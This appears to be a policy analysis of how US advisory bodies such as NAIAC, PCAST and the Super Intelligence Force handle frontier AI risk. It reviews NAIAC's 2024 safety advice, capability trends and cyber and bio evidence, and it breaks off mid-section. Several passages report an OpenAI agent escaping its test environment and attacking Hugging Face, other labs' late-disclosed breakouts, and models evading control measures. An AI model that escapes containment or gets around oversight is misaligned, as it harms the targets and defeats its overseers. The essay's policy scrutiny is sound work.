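# What a US national advisory committee can usefully recommend on frontier AI risk

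## Who advises the US government on frontier AI?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. Only a few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX, and these companies know more about what the models can do than most of the officials who make policy on them. The US government takes outside advice on frontier AI, as it does on radiation, HIV and the care of national monuments, usually through advisory committees. These committees include people from outside government, and they advise federal officials but cannot bind them.

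Such a committee produces findings and recommendations. A finding is something the committee judges to be true, for instance that existing tests would miss a certain hazard. A recommendation is an action it thinks a named part of government should take. Members can hear witnesses, question agencies and companies, and publish their conclusions. They normally cannot write rules, spend public money on the programmes they favour, or compel a company to answer.

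The two most important advisory committees on frontier AI are the National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC), which Congress created, and the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), which the President created. Since October 2026, a White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force has led the administration's work on AI risk. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. Congress also set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee at the Pentagon through *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535*, part of the annual defence act. That committee must meet at least every three months, and its subjects of study include how adversaries might use advanced AI.

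### What makes advice binding

Advice has legal force only once someone with legal power acts on it, which can happen in four main ways. The President can use an executive order to direct federal agencies, for example to have the Commerce Department design a test, but cannot use one to put a new duty on a private company unless an existing law gives the President that power. An agency rule can bind companies, but the agency needs authority from Congress, must usually publish a draft and take comments, and may have to defend the rule in court. A statute is a law that both houses of Congress pass and the President signs, or that two thirds of each house pass over a veto, and it can create new duties, penalties and agencies. An appropriation is a law that provides money. Congress usually authorizes a programme first and funds it separately, so a programme can be authorized but have no money.

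President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 shows how far the first of these reaches. It asks companies to let the government test their most powerful models up to 30 days before release, though they may decline, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). It also tells agencies to develop benchmarks for models' cyber capabilities, set up a clearinghouse for information on vulnerabilities, and strengthen the government's own defences. The National Security Agency decides which systems count as a "covered frontier model", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. A later president could withdraw the order without Congress, which would not be possible with a statute. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) recalls that Trump withdrew President Biden's AI order on his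 first day back in office.

### The Federal Advisory Committee Act

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 (FACA) sets the rules for federal advisory committees. The definition in the U.S. Code (2023) covers any committee, board, council, panel or task force that the President or an agency sets up or uses to get advice. The main exception is for groups made up wholly of full-time or permanent part-time federal employees. Meghan Stuessy and Kathleen Marchsteiner of the Congressional Research Service write in *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)* (2024) that advisory committees, whatever their label, exist in practice to exchange policy ideas and make recommendations.

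A committee under FACA needs a charter before it can meet or act. The charter sets out the committee's objectives, the official it reports to, its expected cost and how long it will need. The members must be fairly balanced in their points of view. Each committee also has a designated federal officer, a government employee who attends every meeting and can adjourn it. Members cannot convene themselves, because this officer must call or approve each meeting.

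Meetings are open to the public unless the government closes one for a recognised reason such as classified material, and the public can see the committee's papers on similar terms. The government must announce a meeting in the *Federal Register*, its official journal, at least 15 days ahead, as noted in The Fulcrum's *Federal AI Advisory Committee Disbanded Under Trump's Executive Order*. When a presidential advisory committee submits a public report to the President, the President or a delegate must tell Congress within a year either what action he proposes or why he proposes none.

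Outsiders enforce these rules by suing. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had directed to advise on military and security uses of AI, did much of its early work in private. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) sued in 2019 and won two rulings. According to EPIC's *Federal Advisory Committee Act*, the commission then had to hold public meetings and hand over thousands of pages of records. In a case that is still open, *Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), three watchdog groups, CREW, Public Citizen and POGO, sued on 2 November 2026 over Project Meridian, a panel on future warfare that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth commissioned in September. They allege that the panel has met at least twice behind closed doors without complying with FACA, and that its members include Elon Musk. The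 defendants include Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief and a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force.

A president can close an advisory committee that he or an agency created, but not one that a law requires. Committees also expire after two years unless the government renews them or a statute provides otherwise. The Fulcrum describes how the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's purchasing and property agency, closed a panel that had begun to study responsible federal use of AI shortly before the 2024 election. On 19 February 2025 Trump signed an order that directed the closing of several named committees and told his White House assistants to identify other unnecessary ones. On 25 February the panel's members learned by email that GSA's acting head had closed it. The article calls the panel a statutory committee, which is probably a mistake, since an agency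 head cannot abolish a committee that Congress has required.

### The National AI Advisory Committee

NAIAC has that protection. Section 5104 of the National AI Initiative Act of 2020 created the committee. The Act became law on 1 January 2021 as part of a defence act, when Congress overrode Trump's veto. The Secretary of Commerce appoints the members after consulting the White House science office, the Attorney General, the Director of National Intelligence and the secretaries of Defense, Energy and State. Members come from universities, non-profits, civil society and companies. They advise the President and the National AI Initiative Office, a White House office that coordinates federal AI work. The committee first met in May 2022.

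The statute lists what the committee must cover, and the *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)* page of NIST, the standards agency that runs the committee's affairs, summarises the list under 13 headings. Many concern the federal AI programme, such as whether the Initiative is making progress, has well-balanced funding or needs updating, and whether the research plan is adequate. Others are broader, including competitiveness, the workforce, international cooperation, societal issues, and accountability and legal rights. No heading is devoted to the danger that a frontier model might do serious harm. The closest is the state of AI science, which in the statute includes progress toward artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people across most intellectual work. The committee therefore relied on a generous but not unreasonable reading of its mandate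 when it issued findings and recommendations on AI safety in May 2024.

In 2026 the committee exists in law but does little visible work. In November, the NIST page, updated on 22 July 2026, still listed no scheduled meetings and gave no date for the last one. Readers have to email to find out who the current members are. NIST still accepts nominations, and according to the page, members may be asked for advice on topics in the administration's AI Action Plan, such as infrastructure and diplomacy. But the committee can meet only if a federal officer calls or approves the meeting, and it is much harder for Congress to make a president's officials use a committee than to stop him from abolishing it.

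Congress could revise the mandate. The House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), the charter for a January 2026 hearing, lists informing future legislation to reauthorize the 2020 act as one of the hearing's purposes. That legislation would be the natural place to add frontier risk to the list of topics or to require a minimum number of meetings a year.

### The President's science advisers

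Presidents of both parties have kept a council like the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), and Trump set up the present one in January 2025 with Executive Order 14177. It can have up to 24 members and gives the President "advice and evidence-based recommendations", according to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Launches PCAST to Restore American Leadership* (2025). Its co-chairs are David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was Trump's first AI czar, and Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. *White House Announces PCAST Members* (Taylor, 2026) reported that Trump named the first 13 members on 25 March 2026, nearly all of them current or former technology chief executives.

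No statute protects PCAST, so Trump could dissolve it at any time, but for now he has extended it. Executive Order 14354, *Continuance of Certain Federal Advisory Committees*, continues the council until 30 September 2027 and assigns it to the Department of Energy for purposes of FACA. The order also passes the President's functions under FACA to the heads of the departments concerned. On a plain reading, the Energy Secretary would therefore tell Congress how the administration plans to respond to a public PCAST report. The President has made a request of PCAST but not of NAIAC.

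### The Super Intelligence Force

That request came through the task force. At the end of September 2026, the heads of six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX) signed a one-page accord at the White House, promising internal checks, outside audits and board reviews of their AI systems. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. On 4 October he announced the task force, with Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge. According to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, three other officials help lead it: Michael from the Pentagon, Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

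The wider membership includes senior officials such as Vice President JD Vance, Hegseth and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, which draws on the *Wall Street Journal*, also lists "external participants", including Sacks and Condoleezza Rice, a former Secretary of State. The Force's charter directs it to review AI risks and how the government now learns of hacks, breaches and other incidents, and to recommend how to strengthen the federal response "under existing authorities". That phrase narrows the job considerably, since a proposal for new legal powers would fall outside it. Officials also told the *Journal* that risk would still be managed mainly through industry.

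The Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, which started a 120-day time limit. The administration can extend the work or hand it to an agency if needed.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 4 October 2026 | Trump announces the Force |
| 15 October 2026 | First meeting: the Force adopts its charter and agrees to commission a risk report from PCAST |
| 12 November 2026 | The Force discusses AI-powered cyberattacks and how to get banks, utilities and the like to report them |
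| 3 December 2026 | Task force members meet the six companies and agree dates for carrying out the accord |
| 31 December 2026 | Companies are to have an internal safety team, an outside auditor and a published plan for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Companies are to have minimum internal standards for those controls; board committees aim to have met |
| 12 February 2027 | The 120 days run out |

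*White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) lists three areas that the PCAST report is to cover. The first is cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure, such as banking, energy and emergency services. The second is biosecurity and dual-use applications, where the same knowledge can be used for medicine or weapons. The third, "model control and accountability", is the vaguest, but presumably includes whether developers can keep a model within the limits they set and who is responsible when they fail. Over the summer, an OpenAI agent (an AI system that carries out many-step tasks with tools and little human prompting) broke out of its test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. Other companies then disclosed breakouts of their own, often weeks or months late.

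It is unclear how the PCAST report relates to the Force's own deadline. The Straits Times' early account, *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton*, reported that the Force itself would write a risk report within the 120 days. After the first meeting, the White House said the science advisers would write a report, but its account, as carried by NDTV, gives no separate due date. PCAST's study will probably inform the Force's, in which case it has to arrive well before 12 February to be of much use. It had not appeared by 6 December 2026. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the 3 December meeting focused on the companies' deadlines and a reassurance about recent discoveries in cryptography.

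The Force has meanwhile taken on practical jobs. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Michael is building a system for companies to warn the government of breaches and jailbreaks, while Clayton and the National Cyber Director run a working group on the accord. The first meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules. The December dates are firmer than anything in the original accord, but *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) notes that the pledges remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. Oddly, *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) found that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the civilian agency that works with power companies and hospitals on digital defence, had no visible part in the Force. Experts told Geller that the Force could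 have trouble working with those operators as a result.

No one in government appears to have said publicly whether the Force itself is subject to FACA. The argument that it is rests on FACA's definition of an advisory committee, which includes task forces that a president sets up for advice, and on the presence of Rice and Sacks. There are also decent arguments that it is not. In a 2005 case over Vice President Cheney's energy task force, the federal appeals court in Washington held that outsiders who attend a committee of officials do not make it a FACA committee unless they have a vote or a veto over its decisions. FACA regulations also exclude bodies whose work is mainly operational, and building a reporting system looks operational.

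FACA's exemption for the Director of National Intelligence probably doesn't cover the Force, because Trump created it rather than Clayton's office. The exemption, which ACUS's *Federal Advisory Committee Act* notes was added by a 2010 law, is for committees that the Director's office sets up or uses, and it requires him to determine that national security prevents compliance. The Federation of American Scientists' *ODNI Intelligence Advisory Committees Identified* describes seven outside panels that advised the office. Even without the exemption, a lawsuit would probably fail unless it could show that Rice or Sacks has a real say in what the Force decides.

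PCAST is a simpler case because Trump's order continues it under FACA. The council must therefore announce the meetings at which it discusses the risk report and let the public attend, except for sessions the government closes. The government will have grounds to close quite a few, because the agenda includes cybersecurity and biological weapons.

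## What did the national committee say about AI safety in 2024?

NAIAC's nine-page *AI Safety* (May 2024) remains the committee's main advice on the subject. Its three findings are that safety has both technical and sociotechnical sides, that the science needs more empirical research, and that testing methods must be diverse. "Sociotechnical" means concerning a technology together with the people and organisations that build and use it. Its two recommendations are that the US AI Safety Institute take a broad view of its field and that the government fund the research base.

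The definition of safety had practical consequences at the time. The Commerce Department had launched the institute at NIST only in November 2023 (it has since changed its name twice and is now CAISSI). Britain had just set up a body with almost the same name, and Japan was planning one. An institute that defined safety as fair hiring software would recruit different people from one that defined it as stopping a model from helping someone make a virus. The committee wanted the institute to cover both, along with most things in between.

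### The March hearing

The committee based its findings on a three-hour online hearing on 5 March 2024, where 15 experts spoke on two panels. According to NAIAC's (2024) agenda, the first panel addressed the question "What do we test for in AI Safety?" and the second covered methods and organisational practice. In another version of the agenda, the first panel is titled "Scoping 'safety' in AI", which is closer to what the committee ended up doing.

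Three of the witnesses came from industry: William Isaac of DeepMind, Angela Jiang of OpenAI, and Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, a trade body founded by leading frontier developers. Most of the others came from universities and non-profits. Chris Inglis, the first National Cyber Director, was the only former senior security official. The agenda lists no specialist in biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, which limited what the committee could learn about those weapons that day. The two panels had 165 minutes in total, or 11 minutes per witness, including opening remarks and questions. Witnesses could also send written statements.

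The committee's Safety, Trust and Rights working group helped prepare the text, and six of its members are listed as contributors. They include Daniel Ho of Stanford, staff of Microsoft, IBM and Salesforce, and Janet Haven, who ran the research institute Data & Society and moderated the first panel. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sat on the full committee but not in this group. The draft was the last of nine considered on the morning of 2 May. NAIAC's *FINAL Meeting Agenda* (2024) allowed two hours and 35 minutes for all nine, which covered subjects as different as police body cameras and AI in medicine. A quorum approved the document, though there can't have been much time to debate it.

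### What the committee found

The committee begins by comparing AI safety with safety in cars, aircraft, civil engineering and computer networks. Engineers in those fields worry about the people and institutions around a machine as well as the machine failing. The committee took its definition of a sociotechnical system from a paper submitted by one of the witnesses, Joshua Kroll of the Naval Postgraduate School. That definition includes the organisations that design and deploy a technology, so a careless company can make an otherwise sound product unsafe.

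Some of the committee's examples involve a technical error. A self-driving car may fail to recognise a pedestrian with dark skin, and people who trust an algorithm too much may not notice its mistakes. In other examples the technology works as its designers intended. A language model can write a persuasive phishing email, which tricks the reader into, say, giving up a password, and the harm comes from the person who sends it. AI that helps choose targets in war may work correctly and still make it easier for its operators to avoid thinking about the consequences.

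The committee gave chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers two sentences and a later mention. It wrote that people concerned with AI safety anticipate such dangers, and it noted a debate over marginal risk, meaning how much an advanced or openly released model adds to what a malicious person could already do. It counted preparing for these dangers as part of safety but did not say how large it thought they were.

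On research, the committee relied heavily on Isaac, who told it that the evidence base for AI evaluation was underdeveloped. Yejin Choi of the University of Washington had a similar complaint about alignment, which here means making a system's outputs match its designers' intentions. Alignment is intuitive and has been studied extensively, but it is difficult to measure. Even red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, lacked agreed best practices. The committee cited a paper that another witness, Hoda Heidari of Carnegie Mellon, wrote with colleagues. They found no standards for documenting or disclosing red-teaming results.

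The finding on methods follows from the other two. If harm depends partly on people and organisations, tests of a model on its own will miss some of it. The committee therefore wanted tests with human users, checks for discrimination, reviews of developers' safety practices, staged releases, and studies of a system's effects before and after release. It accepted that technical testing such as red-teaming can find real vulnerabilities. It cited two witnesses from civil society for the view that technical measures alone are probably not enough, but it also cited Meserole, so this was not only the opinion of the industry's critics.

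Nearly every claim has a footnote naming the witness or paper behind it. This is good practice, and it lets readers easily see how much some claims depend on one or two people.

### Where the two percentages come from

One of the two striking numbers in the document is that safety makes up only two percent of AI research. It comes from *The state of global AI safety research*, which the Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University published in April 2024. The observatory counted about 30,000 safety articles from 2017 to 2022, including only those with English titles or abstracts. The count omits work published solely in Chinese and all non-public research, which presumably includes a good deal of safety work inside companies. The committee nevertheless described the figure as a share of global studies.

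The number also depends on what counts as safety. ETO had analysts label a sample of articles and trained a classifier on their labels. ETO's definition is deliberately broad and covers bias, explainability, resistance to malicious inputs, alignment and monitoring. But it leaves out most policy research and indirect effects, such as whether AI might destabilise certain kinds of government. The committee treats societal effects as part of safety, so the share would be somewhat higher by the committee's definition. The share devoted to catastrophic risk would be much lower than two percent.

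Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* reports that safety research made up 5% of the 172,621 AI papers that American authors published between 2017 and 2021. That would have been a more relevant statistic for advice about American funding. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* extended the observatory's data to 2023 and found that the worldwide share was still about 2%, although the number of safety articles had roughly quadrupled in five years.

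A 2026 count, *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, finds much faster growth at the three leading machine-learning conferences. It used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019. Safety's share, which excludes papers classified under fairness, truthfulness or explainability, rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. The two results are compatible because the observatory's total includes a large amount of applied work that does not appear at these conferences. Only three of the 2,328 safety papers dealt mainly with biological risk, although conference proceedings miss many reports and preprints.

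These percentages can't show how much safety research is enough. If the rest of AI research doubled and safety research stayed the same, safety's share would roughly halve. The two percent figure is decent evidence that the field was small in 2024, but an argument for spending more has to be based on what researchers still don't know.

The committee's other figure is that 86% of generative AI evaluations test what a system can do, not how people use it or how it affects society. It cites Isaac's statement and a 2023 paper that Isaac co-wrote with Laura Weidinger and others, *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, so the two citations amount to one source.

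The 86% is a share of the evaluations that Weidinger's team found, so a quick automated benchmark counts as much as a long field study. Capability tests are cheaper to run and easier to publish, so they would probably dominate any such count. The "capability" category also includes tests of whether a model produces biased or false text, as well as tests of whether it can help with a weapon. The figure supports the committee's claim that sociotechnical testing is rare, but it doesn't show that frontier dangers were getting plenty of attention. The committee added that there was little evidence of companies testing for harm to society, citing the journalist Julia Angwin, though the same footnote points to a contrary statement by Jiang of OpenAI.

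### "Largely speculative"

The document describes the evidence for catastrophic risks as "for now, largely speculative", which is probably its most consequential phrase. The footnote cites no studies, only two witnesses from the first panel, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan of Princeton and Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown. Inglis and Meserole sat on the same panel, but the committee did not record whether they agreed.

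This is weak support for a judgement that a national committee adopted. The judgement was still defensible as a description of early 2024, because nobody had seen an AI catastrophe and the few relevant experiments had measured only part of the problem. *AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) gives the example of an OpenAI study of biological threats. The study compared people who used a language model with people who had only the internet, which Narayanan and Kapoor considered a much better design than earlier studies with no such comparison. But making a weapon also takes a laboratory, reagents and equipment, and the study did not test whether AI helps someone get them.

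So "speculative" could mean that researchers had looked for the danger and found little, or that they had not yet looked properly. The second meaning fits the committee's call for more research, but an official who wanted to ignore the subject could easily have taken the word in the first sense. The evidence has grown since then, and the *International AI Safety Report* (Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) reviews it. Sayash Kapoor, Narayanan's co-author, was in the report's writing group.

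### The October 2023 papers

Seven months earlier the committee had been more willing to describe catastrophes. NAIAC's *The Potential Future Risks of AI* (2023) draws on a hearing of 3 August 2023. It came from a different working group, AI Futures, to which Clark belonged, according to NAIAC's *National AI Advisory Committee* page. Under catastrophic risks, it lists AI that acts in ways its developers don't understand, interference in elections, cyberattacks, bioweapons and social polarisation. Elsewhere the group warned that advanced systems might find ways around the measures meant to control them, which fairly describes the OpenAI agent's breakout in the summer of 2026.

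The sourcing is weaker than in the May document. The group cited a *Forbes Advisor* list of AI statistics and trends as its source for the risk of AI acting unpredictably. But it was more careful about disagreement, noting that experts differ over whether the risks are existential (a threat to humanity's survival), how likely they are and when they might arrive.

The paper also reports measures that experts had suggested, including licensing for certain AI systems, "kill switches" for systems that go rogue, and taking tools that break the rules off the market. Another suggestion was to split safety research into a public part and a classified part, with the classified part covering malicious users and losses of control that threaten national security. The committee recommended none of these measures. NIST's *NAIAC* (2025), an archive of the committee's work, lists the paper under "non-decisional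 documents", which presumably means it was not formal advice to the President.

NAIAC's *On AI and Existential Risk* (2023) is two sentences long. In it, the committee said that arguments about existential risk "should not detract from the necessity of addressing existing risks of AI", and should not crowd out thinking about AI's benefits. It took no position on whether the existential risk is real, and did not add that attention to present harms should not crowd out preparation for worse ones. The members evidently thought the point important, since by NAIAC's own count in May 2024 it had issued only two formal statements in two years. The other supported President Biden's AI order.

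NAIAC's *Generative AI Away from the Frontier* (2023) makes a better argument for breadth. The committee pointed out that less advanced models, including ones anyone can download and modify, are available to far more people than the newest systems. These models might give out information about chemical weapons or computer viruses, expose private data, or produce false content in bulk. Companies knew something about their own models' risks but mostly didn't share it. Users can also alter open models and remove their safeguards, so test results for the original may not apply to modified copies.

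The committee recommended that the administration encourage voluntary risk assessments of the closed models, and that NIST work with universities, civil society and companies on ways to test the open ones. It again took no position on whether AI itself threatens humanity, and called the risks of these systems largely a "known unknown". The committee changed its description from "unknown" in October to "largely speculative" in May, a real change of tone, without citing any new study to explain it.

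### How broad should AI safety be?

The argument for the committee's broad view comes largely from Narayanan and Kapoor. Narayanan presented some of the ideas at the March hearing, and the two published their essay a week later. Their main example is phishing. A phishing email can look just like an ordinary request to open an attachment. The harm comes from the attachment, which the model has no access to, so a developer could stop a model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails at all. They make the same point about biology, where most of the questions a would-be bioterrorist needs to ask are ones that legitimate researchers also ask. They conclude that the main defences against misuse should be outside the model, for example in email scanners.

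The committee quoted the essay's central claim, that AI safety questions cannot be answered "at the levels of models alone", but left out the words just before it, "With a few exceptions". The exceptions include sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so it is worth training models to refuse to make them. Narayanan and Kapoor also limit their argument mainly to misuse and say it applies less strongly to accidents and other failures. They want more testing of what the best models can do, and propose that outside parties do it because developers have little reason to look hard for abilities they can't remove. These tests could find out, for instance, whether AI can automate a whole cyberattack, so that defenders have early warning.

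*AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (Cullen, 2024) replied to the essay on 2 May, the day the committee met to consider its draft. Cullen agreed with the essay on several points but objected to blanket statements. He argued that the best place to intervene is sometimes the model and sometimes the product or the setting, and that it takes skill to tell which. This seems right to me as a general rule, and AI agents have strengthened the case for it. An agent that runs a whole fraud both writes the email and builds the fake website, so it has much of the context that a chatbot in 2024 lacked. A defender of the essay could fairly answer that a criminal can still split the job between several agents, none of which has the full context.

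The committee's other argument for breadth is historical. It mentions the Quebec Bridge, which collapsed during construction in 1907, and the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. The Quebec designers had underestimated the bridge's weight. The consulting engineer, supervising from New York, sent a telegram calling for loading to stop, but it did not reach the site in time. Testing the steel alone would not have revealed this communication failure. The AI breakouts of 2026 also involved an organisational problem, since the companies disclosed them late.

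The first argument for a narrow view is that a new institute with few employees has to choose what to work on. The committee asked it to cover near-term and long-term risks, simple decision software and frontier models, and technical failures and effects on society. Thousands of simple decision systems are in use in hiring, lending, policing and benefits, but there are only a handful of frontier models. Other parts of government already deal with discrimination and consumer fraud, whether or not AI is involved, but in 2024 hardly any of them could test whether an unreleased model would help someone build a weapon.

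Supporters of the broad view can reasonably reply that present harms affect people now and that the evidence for them is better. They can also reply that the institute wouldn't have to examine every system itself, because once it had written a standard for testing hiring software, for example, employers and regulators everywhere could use it. The committee also asked for more money, which would have eased the choice, but it didn't say what the institute should do first if it didn't get the money, which is what a small organisation most needs to know.

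The need for secrecy is the other argument for specialisation. A useful test of whether a model can help with a biological weapon may contain dangerous information, and the people able to judge the answers often need security clearances. The October 2023 proposal for classified research reflected this concern, but the May document does not mention classified work. President Trump's order of June 2026 went much further towards specialisation, with classified benchmarks and a leading role for the National Security Agency.

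Secret tests are hard for outsiders to check, however. A proposal in FAS's *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* criticises the order for letting the same authority set the standards and verify the results, with no qualified outsider to catch mistakes. It recommends using federally funded research centres as independent assessors. Such centres can hold clearances, so this would answer much of the objection without publishing anything dangerous. The value of government vetting is also disputed. A month before the order, Hatheway (2026) argued in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that vetting would not solve the safety problem.

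Much of the disagreement comes from treating the choice of which harms the institute should work on and the choice of which methods it should use as a single decision. The institute can focus on a few harms and still use a wide range of methods. An institute that worked only on catastrophic risks from frontier models would still need to study how developers handle warnings, who can stop a release, and what happens when people use a model in a real laboratory. The committee was persuasive that the institute should use a wide range of methods, but much less persuasive that one small institute should take on every kind of harm.

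In practice, the US AI Safety Institute seems to have leaned toward studying models while listening to other views. The Institute for Advanced Study's *US AI Safety Institute Listening Session with Academic and Civil Society Leaders* (2024) describes a private consultation with the safety institute's leadership and staff before an international meeting that November. The consultation covered benchmarking, risk assessment and testing of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that many AI products run on.

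### Could anyone act on the recommendations?

An official who receives a recommendation needs to know who should do what, with how much money and by when. The May recommendations are weak on these points compared with an earlier NAIAC proposal. According to NAIAC's *Year-Two Insights Report* (2024), the committee asked the administration in 2023 to have at least three agencies try NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to finding and reducing AI risks, and report what they learned within a year.

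| Recommendation | Who acts | What they do | Amount | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expansive view of safety (May 2024) | US AI Safety Institute | Develop evaluation standards for four broad areas | None | None |
| Research base (May 2024) | The federal government, through NIST, the institute, the National Science Foundation, the National Institutes of Health and others | Fund research on measuring AI risks, especially sociotechnical methods | "Substantial" | None |
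| Risk framework trial (2023) | At least three agencies | Use the framework and report lessons | Not a spending proposal | Within one year |

The committee at least made clear who should carry out its recommendation on the institute's approach, but it described the action too vaguely, because "rigorous evaluation standards" could mean a two-page guide or a decade of laboratory work. The committee also did not rank the four areas, so the institute's director could have assigned nearly all the staff to one area and a few people to the rest, and still claimed to be following the advice.

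The funding recommendation has the opposite weakness. It is fairly clear about the kind of research the committee wanted, but it names four agencies and "other agencies as appropriate", so none of them is responsible for the result. The committee also left out Congress, which would have to appropriate the money. The committee could have asked the President to include a specific sum in his next budget request. For the institute, it only cited its own December 2023 advice, NAIAC's *Implementation of the NIST AI Safety Institute* (2023). In the same recommendation, the committee wrote that the government can and should already use known practices such as impact assessments and red-teaming, but it did not say which agencies should begin or on which systems.

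The committee may have been vague because its members had to agree. It had 23 of them, including executives of Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia, a union official and several critics of the industry. Such a group can more easily endorse an expansive view than decide what the institute should leave out. But the same people also made more concrete proposals. NAIAC's *Creating Institutional Structures to Support Safer AI Systems* (2023) proposed a rapid response team for AI, sponsored by several agencies and modelled on existing arrangements for cybersecurity. A month later the committee recommended a system for reporting adverse events. Both proposals were specific enough for an official to disagree with, which is harder to do with a request for breadth.

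## Which frontier risks have enough evidence for federal action?

When NAIAC called the evidence for catastrophic AI risks largely speculative in 2024, no AI agent was known to have broken into a company on its own, and there were few controlled trials of whether AI helps beginners with biology. Both gaps have since at least partly closed, but the evidence is still uneven. Some of it concerns harm to real people or companies, some concerns what models did in tests, and some is argument about what stronger models might do.

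How much evidence the government needs depends on what it plans to do. A few real cases are enough to justify asking companies to report break-ins, because reporting burdens them little. Forbidding a kind of research could do the country serious harm, so officials should want more proof first. With biological weapons, nobody can responsibly wait for an attack, so officials have to judge mostly from experiments.

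### How fast are the models improving?

The best-known measure comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR gives models a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and rates each task's difficulty by how long skilled people take to do it. A model's "time horizon" is the task length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

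A 27-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can replace an employee for 27 hours. In *Against the METR graph* (January 2026), Witkin argued that METR's original tasks were contrived and its sample of human testers small and biased. METR had acknowledged that a computer scores the tasks, that none involves dealing with other agents, and that few penalize mistakes. Real work often differs in all these ways.

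The trend is more reliable than the exact hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the calculation to allow for uncertainty about how long people take, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual spread between people, would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 27 hours could be anything from about 12 to 62 hours.

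METR's update also included tasks that call for judgement, and the models did much worse on those. When asked to design new AI evaluations, they produced none that METR's staff considered useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). They were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Success is easy to check in hacking but not in choosing a research direction, so the capabilities behind some of the risks below should advance faster than those behind others.

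### AI-enabled cyberattack

Criminals and governments already use AI to attack computers. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a group that used Claude against about 30 organisations and got into a few of them. Anthropic believes the group was working for the Chinese state. It estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at a handful of decisions. It also found that Claude sometimes made up results, which slowed the attackers down. Anthropic published few technical details that outsiders could check, so the percentage depends on the company's own judgement.

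Reported attacks are rising too. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* describes a major AI-assisted attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions. It adds that the National Cyber Security Centre received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. Some of that increase may come from victims getting better at recognising AI. "AI-assisted" can also cover anything from a machine-written email to a largely automated break-in.

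Test results point in the same direction. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines frontier models, measures the length of cyber tasks that models can complete on their own. ITPro reports that AISI first found this length doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the doubling time was under five months, and the strongest models released since then are improving faster still. The practice targets in these tests often lack the active defenders that a bank or power company would have, but OpenAI's agents showed in July 2026 that the skills carry over to at least one real company.

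How bad this could get is still disputed. No one has shown that AI lets a small group shut down a country's electricity or payments for weeks. The 2026 International AI Safety Report considered it uncertain whether attackers or defenders will gain more from AI, because defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws first. This uncertainty is a good reason not to assume the worst, but officials don't need to resolve it before acting, because attacks are already reaching public services and a hospital with an old computer system may have to wait months for a repair that an AI could find in an afternoon.

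### Help with biological or chemical weapons

The public evidence on biological risk comes almost entirely from experiments in which beginners try a task with or without AI. The results depend heavily on whether the task is on paper or in a laboratory.

AI helps non-experts a lot with written and computer-based biology tasks. In 2025 Anthropic gave small groups of people without relevant expertise up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. According to the company's system card for Claude Opus 4, people using the internet scored 25% on average, and people who also had that model scored 63%. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers a larger set of tests on more than 30 models, found that non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recovering a virus as those using only the internet. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico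 Biology Tasks* (2026), from a team that included Scale AI and SecureBio, found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology problems as novices without it.

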